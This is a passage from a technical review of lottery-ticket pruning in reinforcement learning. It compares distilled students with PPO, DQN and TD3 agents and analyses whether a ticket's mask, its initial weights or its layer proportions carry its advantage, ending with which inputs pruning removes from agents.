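The biggest change between the 2021 preprint and the 2022 version is that the comparison no longer includes the maze. On that task, the preprint compared distilled students with an off-policy agent and found similar sparsity. DQN also tolerated more pruning than PPO there. The 2022 version still has DQN agents on the maze but no distilled students to compare them with, so its main result rests on PPO, an on-policy method.

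In the 2022 appendix, Vischer and colleagues pruned both DQN agents and students that copied DQN experts on four MinAtar games, with five runs of each. The results could be used for an off-policy comparison, but they plotted them separately to show how much the mask matters in each case. They did not compare the sparsity at which the two kinds of agent start to fail.

New tasks can't account for the whole reversal, because both versions include Cart-Pole with a PPO agent. The 2022 text doesn't mention the earlier conclusion or give a reason for abandoning it. Part of the reason may be that neither version sets a tolerance for lost return, so two people could read the same pair of noisy curves differently.

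### The argument for a larger ticket

The reasoning in the 2022 version needs three premises, of which the last is implicit:

1. Cloning an expert and learning from reward differ only in the problems that reinforcement learning adds. These are non-stationarity, exploration and credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action earned a reward.
2. Agents that learn from reward start to lose performance at lower sparsity than cloned ones.
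3. The sparsity at which iterative magnitude pruning starts to hurt shows how many weights the problem requires.

If all three hold, the added problems take extra weights to solve. Vischer and colleagues are inconsistent about which problem is responsible. In the abstract, they name the shift in the data. In the section that reports the comparison, they name the shift in one sentence and exploration in the next.

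For the second premise, they report that the best return of the reinforcement-trained agents drops at "significantly earlier stages" of pruning on all six tasks in the comparison, but they don't give a figure for how much earlier. They plot averages over 15 runs for Cart-Pole and Acrobot and 10 for the PyBullet tasks, which is a lot for this literature. The consistency across tasks makes the gap hard to dismiss as noise, at least for PPO.

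### Other differences between cloning and learning from reward

The first premise is false as stated, because the two kinds of agent also differed in how long they trained, what they trained on and which networks were pruned. Some of these differences could produce a gap like the one in the plots, while others would tend to hide one.

The training budgets were far from equal:

| Task | Steps for the cloned student | Steps for the PPO agent | Ratio |
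|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 |
| Acrobot | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| PyBullet tasks | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 3 |

The PPO agents degraded earlier despite having more data, so a simple shortage of data does not explain the difference. However, each step gives a student more information than it gives an agent. In each Cart-Pole state, the expert gives its student a probability for both actions, say 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. A PPO agent observes only the outcome of the action it took, and has only a noisy estimate of how good that action was.

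The comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation depends on how much spare training time each budget left. Vischer and colleagues describe their budgets as generous and set them in advance, but sparse agents tend to learn more slowly, as Debes found. A sparse PPO agent could therefore run out of time at a sparsity where a sparse student still has plenty. Its failure would not show that it has too few weights to learn the task. Training the failed agents for three or four times as long would show whether they lacked time or weights.

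The quality of the expert matters because a student can rarely do much better than the policy it copies. Suppose an expert earns 400 points on a task where a dense PPO agent earns 500. Pruning might lower the PPO agent's return to 400 while the student's stays at 400. Only the PPO agent has degraded, yet the two perform equally well at that sparsity. A fair comparison needs dense students and dense agents that start at about the same return, or a single fixed return that both have to reach.

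The scoring rule probably biases the results against the 2022 conclusion. If three evaluations of a sparse agent during training give returns of 150, 480 and 210, the rule records the best, 480, although the average is 280. This favors unstable agents, and learning from reward is usually less stable than copying an expert. Without the rule, the reinforcement-trained agents would probably have looked worse, so the rule is unlikely to have created the gap.

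Pruning the critic may well have widened the gap between PPO agents and distilled students on the PyBullet tasks. A PPO agent has a policy network, or actor, and a value network, or critic, but a student that copies action probabilities needs only the actor. On the PyBullet tasks, Vischer and colleagues pruned both of the PPO agent's networks, so the agent, unlike the student, had to learn with a sparse critic. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that actors tolerate much higher sparsity than critics do. A sparse critic can't fully explain why PPO agents needed larger tickets, because on Cart-Pole and Acrobot the critic stayed dense and the agents still failed at lower sparsity than the students.

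Finally, a teacher's outputs might make sparse networks easier to train even when the training data and targets don't shift, in which case stationarity would not explain all of the students' advantage. The success of the distillation loss in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* is only weak evidence for this, because searches that used ordinary labels also did well.

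### Too few weights, or the wrong ones

The most doubtful premise is the implicit one, that a pruned agent fails because it has too few connections. Iterative magnitude pruning finds only one mask, and that mask might have enough connections but in the wrong places.

Vischer and colleagues started from the second possibility. They suspected that pruning removes weights needed for exploration, and predicted that agents trained by reinforcement learning would therefore degrade at lower sparsity than distilled agents. The experiment confirmed this prediction, but they attributed the result to the number of weights. The experiment supports that explanation no more than their original one.

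The cloned students are themselves evidence against the simplest version of the claim. A student that plays well with a few hundred weights proves that a few hundred weights are enough to play well. Nothing stops a reinforcement-trained network of the same shape from having that mask and those final weights. So if agents need more weights, they need them in order to *learn* the policy, as Rusu and colleagues suspected of DQNs. (For a PPO actor this is clear-cut. A DQN has to represent the value of every action, though its students learn to do that too.)

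### A test with an off-policy agent

The best independent evidence comes from *RLx2* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a form of dynamic sparse training. The network is sparse from the first step and regularly swaps its weakest connections for new ones. The experiments mostly use TD3, an off-policy method for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. TD3 trains an actor to choose actions and two critics to estimate Q-values. Like a DQN, it learns from a replay buffer and bootstrapped targets.

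The tasks were to make four simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) run or hop. All the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. On Ant, the sparse actor kept 4% of its weights (about 3,800 of 96,000), and the critics kept 12%.

At these sparsities, Tan and colleagues compared three kinds of mask:

- a random mask, fixed throughout training
- the final mask of an earlier RLx2 run, also fixed, which they call the winning ticket
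- a mask that keeps changing during training, which is RLx2 itself

They trained each separately with reinforcement learning, where the agent learned from reward with sparse critics, and with behavioural cloning, where a well-trained expert replaced the critics in guiding the actor.

In cloning on Ant, the fixed ticket and the changing mask both performed almost as well as the dense network, and the random mask did worst. In reinforcement learning, only the changing mask kept up with the dense agent, while the fixed ticket and the random mask fell well short. On the other three tasks, fixed tickets also did well in cloning but trailed the changing mask in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning agents need their connections to change during training because bootstrapped targets keep moving.

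This supports the 2022 conclusion of Vischer and colleagues with a different algorithm, different tasks and a stricter score, the average over the last 30 evaluations. It also fills part of the off-policy gap left by the missing maze comparison. But the "winning ticket" here differs from the kind that Frankle and Carbin defined, as Tan and colleagues point out in a footnote. Iterative magnitude pruning derives its mask from a trained dense network, while this mask is the set of connections a sparse network had after many swaps. Tan and colleagues also mask the random weights before training begins, so connections added later were never part of the initial network, which leaves little of the idea of lucky initial weights.

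Another of their experiments shows that the source of the mask matters. They took the final masks from RLx2 and from RigL, an older dynamic method that swaps connections by the same rule but uses ordinary TD3 training, then reset the weights and retrained with each mask fixed. The RLx2 masks did much better on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, though not on HalfCheetah. So a better search can produce a better fixed ticket, and iterative magnitude pruning might have produced a better one still. Debes applied iterative magnitude pruning to soft actor-critic, a close relative of TD3, and some of the resulting tickets outscored their dense agents.

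Two other features of the design limit what the test can show. For each task, Tan and colleagues chose the highest sparsity at which RLx2 stayed within 3% of the dense agent, which is the setting most favourable to a changing mask. They tested the tickets only at that sparsity, so the results don't show how much larger a fixed ticket would have to be to work. The cloning runs also had no critics, so the comparison again changes the number of sparse networks along with the learning problem.

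### How firmly a fixed mask fails

Later work makes the need for a changing mask look like a matter of degree. *RNM-TD3* (2026) compared fixed and changing masks in TD3 agents on newer versions of the same kind of task, with Humanoid in place of Hopper. Its fixed masks follow a regular pattern that suits current hardware, for example keeping one weight in every group of four. As a share of the dense agent's return, the results on HalfCheetah and Ant were:

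| Task | Sparsity | Fixed mask | RLx2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 96% | 95% |
| HalfCheetah | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| HalfCheetah | 87.5% | 68% | 80% |
| Ant | 50% | 105% | 93% |
| Ant | 75% | 93% | 101% |

At 50% sparsity, a fixed mask did as well as RLx2 or better on these two tasks, and it also stayed within six points of the dense agent on Humanoid and Walker2d. A changing mask showed an advantage at 75%. Returns vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 28 points for the fixed masks in the table. Single comparisons therefore don't mean much, but the trend is sensible.

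RLx2 also did worse here than in its original tests. At 87.5% sparsity it reached between 64% and 83% of the dense agent's return on the four tasks, whereas Tan and colleagues had reported about 100% on average with even fewer weights. This weakens the argument that a few weights are enough for reinforcement learning if their positions can change during training, although it is not a strict replication because the task versions and training details differ.

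Changing the mask can also make training harder, because it adds another source of non-stationarity, as *Topology-Aware Revival for Efficient Sparse Training* (2026) argues. The network's structure then shifts along with its data. The sparse agents in *RNM-TD3* did best when the mask changed only about every 5,000 environment steps, whereas image classifiers trained in a similar way usually update theirs at every step. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random pruning before training, with no changes afterwards, is enough to make much larger agents trainable. This result concerns whether large networks can learn at all, not how small a network can get, but it contradicts any general rule that a reinforcement learning agent needs a changing mask.

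### Which of the causes the evidence points to

Several experiments remove one of the added problems and keep the others. The most direct is a small test by Tan and colleagues on a pole-balancing task. They trained sparse TD3 agents with RigL twice, once with ordinary critics and once with Q-values from a fully trained dense expert. Both agents gathered their own data. The agent with the expert's Q-values did better, so at least part of the difficulty comes from the targets. However, the test covered only one easy task, and the mask changed during training in both runs.

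Tan and colleagues' larger experiments support this. With ordinary TD3 training, agents with fixed random masks averaged 59% of the dense agent's return. The same kind of agent averaged 84% with their two changes to value learning, which use more real rewards in each target and discard outdated data. The masks were no better than before, so the critics' better targets and fresher data closed more than half of the shortfall.

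Ma, Li and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, though they were asking a different question. Their agents have three parts, which learn from the same experience. An encoder learns to predict the next state and reward, a critic learns from bootstrapped targets, and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. They varied the training of one part at a time, at 60% sparsity, on two hard tasks, dog running and humanoid running.

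Only the critic consistently benefited from changing its connections during training, and mainly when it was made several times larger. The encoder did well as an ordinary dense network once its architecture was good enough, and the actor did best with a fixed sparse mask. The data shifted for all three, but only the critic had to learn from its own changing estimates, so bootstrapped targets look like a better explanation than shifting data for why it benefited. However, the experiments measured whether large networks keep learning, at a sparsity where small agents rarely have trouble.

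Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, removes exploration and shifting data but keeps the bootstrapped targets. *RNM-TD3* cites 2021 work by Arnob and colleagues in which offline agents with masks fixed before training stayed competitive at about 95% sparsity. This seems to count against bootstrapped targets as the main obstacle, although offline methods usually also train the agent to copy the recorded actions to some degree, which makes them partly a form of cloning.

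None of this carries over easily to the PPO results. On Cart-Pole and Acrobot, the PPO critic was dense, so those agents' early failure cannot be explained by sparse critics training on targets that contain their own errors. Exploration, shifting data and the noisier learning signal remain possible causes. The gaps found by Vischer and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues may therefore have different causes, even though both look like evidence that reinforcement learning needs larger tickets.

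### An experiment that would separate the causes

The published comparisons jump from cloning, with none of the added problems, to reinforcement learning, with all of them. A value-based agent makes the steps in between easy to build, because a DQN and its distilled student have the same kind of output and differ only in where their data and targets come from. Each can be varied separately:

| Source of the data | Targets from an expert's Q-values | Targets from the agent's own estimates |
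|---|---|---|
| Fixed records of the expert's play | Distillation | Offline reinforcement learning |
| A dense agent's experience, replayed in its original order | Data shift, targets fixed | Data shift, targets move |
| The sparse agent's own play | Data depend on the agent, targets fixed | Ordinary DQN |

The second row adds shifting data, but the sparse agent still doesn't have to explore, because a dense agent has already done it. In the last row, the sparse agent must explore for itself. Moving from left to right adds bootstrapping, and with it credit assignment. Running iterative magnitude pruning in all six conditions would show which of these changes reduce tolerance for pruning. Each condition needs its own dense network for comparison, because an offline agent that sees only expert play can fail even without pruning.

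Swapping masks would test whether the DQN's ticket fails because it has too few weights or because pruning kept the wrong ones. A researcher would take the mask from a distilled student, reset the weights and train that network as an ordinary DQN. If it learned well at a sparsity where the DQN's own ticket failed, then the DQN's ticket had enough weights but the pruning procedure kept the wrong ones. If it also failed, the case that reinforcement learning needs more weights than distillation would be stronger but not proved, because another mask might work.

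The scoring rules would have to be fixed beforehand. They would set how large a drop in return counts as a loss, use an average over late evaluations instead of the best one, and give any agent that fails a longer run to check whether it is only learning slowly. With 20 rounds of pruning and ten repeats, the six conditions take 1,260 training runs. At the 80,000 steps that Vischer and colleagues used for Cart-Pole, that is about 100 million steps, which is manageable. On the maze, where the 2021 comparison found no gap, each run takes 5 million steps, for a total of 6.3 billion.

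## Which part of a ticket matters: mask, initial weights or layer proportions

Moving a mask from a distilled student into a DQN makes sense only if the mask gives the ticket its advantage. But a ticket also has particular initial weights, and its mask sets how many weights each layer keeps. The usual control, a random sparse network of the same size, changes the mask, initial weights and layer proportions all at once. Vischer and colleagues added two intermediate controls to separate the three effects step by step.

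### The four conditions

Imagine a layer with initial weights 0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. Pruning keeps the first, third and sixth. The network has one other layer of six weights, where pruning keeps only one, so four of the twelve weights remain. The names of the conditions give the treatment of the mask first and of the weights second:

| Condition | The layer before retraining | What it keeps from the ticket |
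|---|---|---|
| mask/weights | 0.4, 0, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.6 | Everything (this is the ticket) |
| mask/permuted | −0.1, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.4 | Mask and layer proportions |
| permuted/permuted | 0, 0.6, 0, −0.1, 0.4, 0 | Layer proportions |
| random/re-init | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0 | Only the size of the whole network |

Mask/permuted shuffles the surviving initial weights within each layer but keeps the connections in place. Permuted/permuted also moves the connections, though this layer still has three of them. Random/re-init draws new values for all the weights and a new mask for the whole network, which in this draw leaves only one connection in this layer and three in the other.

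Suppose the four networks score 90, 85, 60 and 40 after training. The 5-point gap between mask/weights and mask/permuted measures the value of having particular initial weights in particular places. The 25-point gap between mask/permuted and permuted/permuted measures the value of the mask's positions within each layer. The last 20-point gap measures the value of the layer proportions. The three gaps add up to the lottery ticket effect of 50 points.

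This subtraction assumes that the parts contribute separately, which may not be true. If a mask helps only in combination with its own initial weights, the scores might be 90, 40, 40 and 40. The subtraction then attributes all 50 points to the initial weights, although scrambling only the mask would have lowered the score by the same amount.

The step from permuted/permuted to random/re-init also changes two things, the layer proportions and the surviving initial values. Weights that start large tend to end large, so pruning tends to keep them, and a shuffled ticket therefore probably starts with larger weights than a freshly drawn network. Some of the last 20 points could come from that difference in scale.

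The answer also depends on the sparsity. On an easy task with little pruning, all four networks may reach the maximum score, so there are no gaps between them, even if some part of the ticket would matter at higher sparsity.

### Old masks with new weights in image classifiers

Frankle and Carbin kept each LeNet ticket's mask and drew new initial weights three times. The reinitialized networks fell below the dense network's accuracy with 21.1% of the weights left, whereas the original tickets did so only at 2.9%. With 21% left, the original tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the reinitialized networks and were half a percentage point more accurate. Both kinds of network fitted the training images perfectly at this size, so the accuracy gap came from how well they generalized to new images.

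Frankle and Carbin found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so the tickets' initial weights were not simply close to their trained values already.

The evidence for the mask was stronger in their convolutional networks. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, the accuracy of the re-initialised networks stayed steady or even rose under moderate pruning, so the mask alone may have helped.

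*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* disputes the importance of the initial weights altogether. Its ResNet-50 tickets clearly beat new random weights only at the lower of two learning rates, and VGG-16 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 after one-shot pruning:

| Learning rate | Sparsity | Dense | Ticket | Same mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
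| 0.1 | 95% | 93.76% | 93.18% | 93.05% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 92.69% | 92.58% | 91.83% |

The original weights help by about 0.7 points at the low learning rate and by almost nothing at the high one. The suggested explanation is that small steps leave the final weights near their starting values, so those values matter more. This seems to conflict slightly with the finding that ticket weights move further than others, but both could be true, because that finding is only about weights within the same network.

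The same paper tested structured pruning, which removes whole filters instead of scattered weights. The original initial weights made no difference at either learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, a ResNet-56 reached 92.72% accuracy with them and 92.75% with new random weights. This would be expected if such pruning finds only layer proportions. Every surviving filter is dense, so with new random weights only the number of filters left in each layer matters.

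The case against initial weights weakens once warmup is added. The 2020 experiments by Frankle and colleagues on stability included the same mask with new weights and a random mask, so the subtraction also works on their results. These are the gaps in percentage points, with the mask's positions and layer proportions taken together:

| Network | Ticket minus random mask | Due to initial weights | Due to mask |
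|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| VGG-16 with warmup | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second and third rows differ only in VGG-16's training schedule, yet the source of the ticket's advantage shifts from the mask to the initial weights. The VGG-16 trained without warmup also failed to match its dense network. So for VGG-16, the initial weights seem to matter when the ticket matches the dense network, and hardly at all when it only beats a random network.

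Keeping the mask but using new random weights can lower accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.09% accuracy when it kept its trained weights. With new random weights, it reached 73.69%, or 74.91% with longer training.

### Signs instead of values

Zhou and colleagues asked which property of the initial weights a ticket needs. In LeNet and the three small convolutional networks from the 2018 experiments, they took the surviving weights and drew new values for them, shuffled them within each layer (mask/permuted), or set them all to the same size. None of these versions trained as well as the original ticket.

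All three worked much better once each weight had the same sign as the original. Even the crudest version did about as well as the ticket. It set every surviving weight in a layer to +α or −α, where α is the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights. In the toy layer, this would turn 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6 into α, −α and α. The shuffled version above, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, has the wrong sign in two of its three places.

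Zhou and colleagues suggest that the optimiser does well from any starting point with the right combination of signs but has trouble moving a weight through zero. So at least in small classifiers, a ticket's initial weights matter only through their signs, a much weaker requirement than the original paper had in mind.

*Find A Winning Sign* (2025) starts from learning rate rewinding, a variant of iterative pruning that keeps the trained weights after each round and restarts only the learning rate schedule. The resulting sparse network's mask, weight signs and normalisation-layer parameters can transfer its good performance to any randomly initialised network. Normalisation layers rescale the signals between layers, and a modified version of the method relies less on their parameters. The signs come from a trained network, so the information they carry was learned rather than drawn at random.

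### Layer proportions

A mask may need to be right only about how much of each layer to keep. In one test in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, an automatic method chose which 60% of the channels (filter outputs) to remove from VGG-16. It kept all 128 in the fourth convolutional layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. Networks with layer proportions found this way, when trained from new random weights, matched evenly pruned networks that had five times as many parameters.

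Layer proportions found in one network can also be used in another. When pruning individual weights, the researchers averaged the pattern of surviving weights in each stage of a pruned VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, and used it to design a sparse VGG-19 for CIFAR-100. This network was sometimes slightly worse than one made by pruning the VGG-19 directly, but much better than one made by uniform pruning. For residual networks the advantage often disappeared, because pruning removed nearly the same share of weights from every stage.

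Kuhn and colleagues ran a finer set of controls in 2026 on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, in both ordinary and Bayesian versions. They redrew the weights under the ticket's mask, or kept the weights and shuffled the mask in one of three ways:

- within each layer, which preserves the layer proportions
- evenly, so that every layer has the same sparsity
- across the whole network, which can leave a small layer with almost nothing

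For ResNet-18 and VGG-11, redrawing the weights and shuffling the mask within layers both performed nearly as well as the original ticket, while the other two shuffles lost the ticket's advantage. Layer proportions therefore explain much of the effect in these networks. Redrawing the weights did slightly better than shuffling the mask within layers, so the exact positions of the kept weights also seem to help.

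The third network was ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Every control fell well behind the original mask with the original weights. The mask and the initial weights interact, so subtracting a control's score from the ticket's can't separate their contributions. The initial weights would appear to account for nearly all of the ticket's advantage over redrawn weights, but the mask would appear to account for nearly all of its advantage over a shuffled mask.

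### Why a good mask can fail with new weights

One explanation for such interactions is that the neurons of a hidden layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two dense networks trained from different random weights can therefore learn similar features in different neurons. If neuron 5 responds to wheels in one network and to sky in the other, a mask that keeps the connections neuron 5 uses to detect wheels is unlikely to suit neuron 5 in the second network.

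Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this by reordering the mask. They took these steps:

1. Train dense networks A and B from different random weights.
2. Find a mask for A by iterative magnitude pruning.
3. Match each neuron in A with the neuron in B whose outputs are most similar on the training data.
4. Rearrange A's mask in the same way.
5. Apply the rearranged mask to B's weights and train.

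The rearranged mask performed better than the unchanged one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for ResNet-20 the gap grew with sparsity. Rearranging the mask worked better in wider networks, where the matching is more accurate. Some of the damage from new initial weights therefore comes from a mismatch between the mask and the network, and that part is little evidence that the original weights were lucky.

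The method does not support the original hypothesis, though. Adnan and colleagues had to start from B's weights at an early point in training, because the rearranged mask did not train well from B's random initial weights. A's own ticket did not train well from A's random initial weights either. The method also saves no computation, because both dense networks have to finish training before anyone can match their neurons.

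### What carries the effect in agents

Vischer and colleagues ran the four conditions on distilled students and on agents that learn from reward. The main source of the lottery ticket effect was:

| Learner | Network | Tasks | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | Fully connected | Maze, Cart-Pole, MinAtar | Mask |
| Distilled student | Convolutional | MinAtar | Mask, but more from initial weights on Asterix and Space Invaders |
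| PPO | Fully connected | Cart-Pole | Mask |
| DQN | Fully connected | Maze, MinAtar | Mask |
| DQN | Convolutional | MinAtar | Mask in most games |

In fully connected networks, shuffling the surviving initial weights usually reduced performance only slightly, whether the network copied an expert or learned from reward. This also seems to hold for off-policy learning, at least on the maze and the miniature Atari games.

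The evidence that convolutional networks depend more on initial weights is weaker than the 2021 preprint's summary suggests. It comes mainly from distilled students playing two games. For convolutional DQN agents playing the same four games, the mask again explained most of the effect. Neither version of the paper quantifies "most", so these conclusions rest on reading noisy curves.

In LeNet, new initial weights lowered accuracy by half a percentage point when 21% of the weights remained. This is a clear result because repeated runs of a digit classifier barely differ, but an effect of the same relative size on an agent's return would be hidden by the variation between runs. The agent experiments therefore show that the initial weights aren't the part of a ticket that matters most, but they can't rule out a smaller contribution.

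Noise might also explain why initial weights appear irrelevant in these agents, even though shuffling them hurt the LeNet that Zhou and colleagues pruned. That LeNet is small and fully connected, like most of the agents, so those two properties can't be enough to make initial weights irrelevant.

The mask plausibly matters more in fully connected agents than in convolutional ones. Masking a fully connected first layer can cut off individual inputs that the task doesn't need, whatever values the remaining weights have. A convolutional filter slides across the whole screen, so masking its weights cannot blank out one particular square. A convolutional network has to encode what matters in another way, which may depend more on the values of its weights.

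But removing useless inputs can't be the whole explanation. In one version of the maze, Vischer and colleagues multiplied the 1,200 input values by a fixed random matrix, so every input mixed values from the entire maze. The mask still contributed most, as it did when the agent received the maze as 600 colour values. The ticket effect for a DQN also persisted under both dropout and a penalty on large weights.

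### When keeping the layer proportions does harm

On the PyBullet control tasks, where Vischer and colleagues pruned both of the PPO agent's networks, the order of the last two conditions reversed. Permuted/permuted, which keeps the ticket's layer proportions, did worse than random/re-init, which keeps only its total size. Taken literally, the subtraction implies that the layer proportions hurt performance.

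The likely reason is that extreme layer proportions work only when the remaining weights are in the right positions. Global pruning can remove a far larger share of one layer, or of one of the two networks, than of another. Suppose the agent keeps 5% of its weights overall but only 10 of the 512 in its actor's output layer. In the ticket, training has selected those 10 weights, and they lead from neurons that still receive useful signals. After a shuffle, many of them may lead from neurons that have lost all their inputs, and some of the agent's joints may receive no signal. A random mask at 5% would keep about 26 weights in that layer, which is safer when their positions are random.

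The paper is inconsistent about whether this reversal persists when only the actor is pruned. According to a caption in its appendix, the reversal persists. If the caption is right, the harmful imbalance lies between the actor's own layers and cannot come only from how pruning divides the weights between actor and critic.

Layer proportions also depend on the scale of the initial weights, not only on what the task requires, because global pruning removes more from layers that start with small weights. The initial weights therefore indirectly influence even the mask/permuted and permuted/permuted networks, which inherit these proportions.

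### What remains of the lucky initialisation

If shuffled initial weights do as well as the original ones, the ticket didn't win because of lucky starting values. This doesn't contradict the formal hypothesis, which claims only that a winning ticket exists, since a ticket whose weights can be shuffled without harm is still a winning ticket. But it does weaken Frankle and Carbin's explanation. They wrote that winning tickets have "initial weights that make training particularly effective", and that structure alone couldn't account for their success, whereas for most of the agents above, structure alone accounts for most of that success.

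Shuffling the initial weights within each layer preserves the set of values, including their scale and the balance of positive and negative signs. A defender of the original explanation could fairly object that drawing new weights under the same mask would be a harder test, which the four conditions don't include. But if a layer needs only a reasonable scale and a mixture of signs, almost any random draw will provide them, so the objection doesn't support the more specific claim that a ticket's initial weights were lucky.

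A stronger reply is that the mask already reflects the luck of the initial draw. Iterative magnitude pruning derives its mask from a training run that began at the initial weights, so the mask might record which of them turned out to be useful. The result would then look like an effect of structure even though the initial weights had determined that structure.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that a mask contains information from training. They froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and the networks did worse except at high sparsity. They then set pruned weights to zero only if they had shrunk during training, and froze the rest at their initial values. These networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Setting a weight to zero seems to help mainly when training was already moving it toward zero, so masking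 makes some of the changes that training would have made. That would also explain why applying a mask alone can raise an untrained classifier's accuracy well above chance.

This supports the idea that the mask depends on the initial weights, but it also means that the advantage comes from a completed training run on the task. Finding a ticket is therefore closer to a search than to a lottery.

Vischer and colleagues don't claim that their result extends to image classification, where they accept that initial weights may matter more. They leave open when the same would be true in reinforcement learning. The results with warmup suggest that training settings could be a factor, since VGG-16 depended on its initial weights only under a schedule that let the ticket match the dense network. Nobody seems to have checked this for the agents.

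### A toy model of what a ticket preserves

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Alon Bebchuk and Nir Shavit, May 2026) offers a possible way to avoid choosing between mask and weights. Its networks learn logical formulas, such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". A neuron can detect the first group by giving positive effective weights to A, B, C and D, so the researchers can see from these weights which neuron has learned which group.

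Each effective weight is a sum over several actual weights, so deleting one actual weight can change the sum's sign. If the contributions to A are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, they sum to −0.1, which has the wrong sign for the detector. Removing the −0.5 gives 0.4, which has the right sign. If the weights were shuffled, the same deletion would remove some other number. In this model, the mask's effect depends on the particular initial values. Bebchuk and Shavit accordingly define the ticket in terms of weights as a mask plus its initial values.

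They compared several ways of spending the same number of first-layer weights, averaged over five runs for each of three versions of the input layer:

| Network | First-layer weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16 neurons | 256 | 70.7% |
| Random mask, 32 neurons | 256 | 73.6% |
| Ticket from initial weights, 32 neurons | 256 | 76.7% |
| Dense, 32 neurons | 512 | 77.1% |

Spreading the weights over more neurons helped even with a random mask, and the ticket closed most of the remaining gap to the larger dense network. The ticket also reproduced 53% of the dense network's detectors on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask.

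Both sparse networks began with near-complete detectors (those with at most one wrong sign) at about 37% of all possible places. At the places where the dense network eventually formed its detectors, however, 67% of the ticket's starting patterns were nearly complete, compared with 46% for the random mask.

Even with 53% recovered, many detectors did not reappear on their original neurons. The sparse network often learned a detector for the same group on a different neuron, sometimes because the original neuron was already crowded with other detectors. Recovery rates were consistently higher when a detector counted as recovered on any neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves *families* of features, meaning the set of things the network can detect, but need not preserve the particular neurons or weights.

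This would explain why a ticket can still work after many different changes. If several arrangements of weights can rebuild the same family of features, some shuffling needn't break a ticket, and how much shuffling it can withstand would depend on how many such arrangements the network can fit. The networks of agents on small control tasks might fit many. But the comparison above doesn't test this directly, because it includes no network with the ticket's mask and shuffled weights. Bebchuk and Shavit also limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

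## What the mask removes from an agent's input

In fully connected agents, the mask accounts for most of a ticket's advantage. Its effect is easiest to interpret in the first layer, because each weight there connects to one input with a known meaning, such as the angle of a pole or the presence of an enemy on one square of a maze. Vischer and colleagues found that iterative magnitude pruning often removed every connection from some of these inputs while the agent still performed well.

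### How pruning makes an agent blind

If the mask sets all of an input's first-layer weights to zero, that input has no effect on the first layer's neurons, and later layers cannot recover its value. A single surviving connection still lets the information through.

In a Cart-Pole network with 128 neurons in its first layer, each input has 128 connections, and the agent loses an input only if pruning removes all of them. If a mask removes 95% of the layer's connections at random, the probability that a given input loses all 128 is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%. At 98.8% sparsity, where a 20-round search ends, the probability is 21%, so chance could more easily explain a lost input.

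Vischer and colleagues measure how much an input still matters by adding up the absolute values of the weights leaving it. An input with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0 scores 0.7, and an input that scores zero has no effect on the agent's output.

### Unreachable squares and distant bullets

The maze's 1,200 inputs form six maps of the grid, one for each type of object. The layout is the same in every game, and the two enemies walk back and forth inside gaps in the wall. In the enemy maps, pruning deleted only squares that no enemy can reach. The map of the agent's position lost the fewest connections.

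Unreachable squares are the easiest case, because their inputs are always zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so training never moves the weights attached to these squares, and they end up among the smallest once other weights have grown. In a digit classifier, pruning removes the pixels around the edge of the image for the same reason.

The inputs that pruning removed in the MinAtar games do change during play, which makes them more interesting:

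| Game | What pruning removed | Why the agent may not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Enemy bullets more than one step away | Dodging at the last step is enough |
| Freeway | Most of the map for the slowest cars | A slow car matters only when it is close |
| Breakout | The row where the ball leaves play | The game is over once the ball gets there |

In all three, pruning also reduced the map of the agent's position to the row or column in which it can move.

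The explanation is most convincing for Freeway, the only one of the three games where heavy pruning did little harm. Some of the decline on Space Invaders might come from the mask removing distant bullets, which a stronger player could use to plan a path between several at once.

### Control tasks with few inputs

Cart-Pole and Acrobot have no obviously useless inputs. Vischer and colleagues expected pruning to weaken all of them at about the same pace, but it removed half or more of the inputs on both tasks. They later added two PyBullet tasks, in which a simulated body learns to walk:

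| Task | Inputs | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 4 | Cart position and velocity | Pole angle and angular velocity |
| Acrobot | 6 | Sine and cosine of both joint angles | Two angular velocities |
| Walker2D | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Ant | 28 | 6 | 22 |

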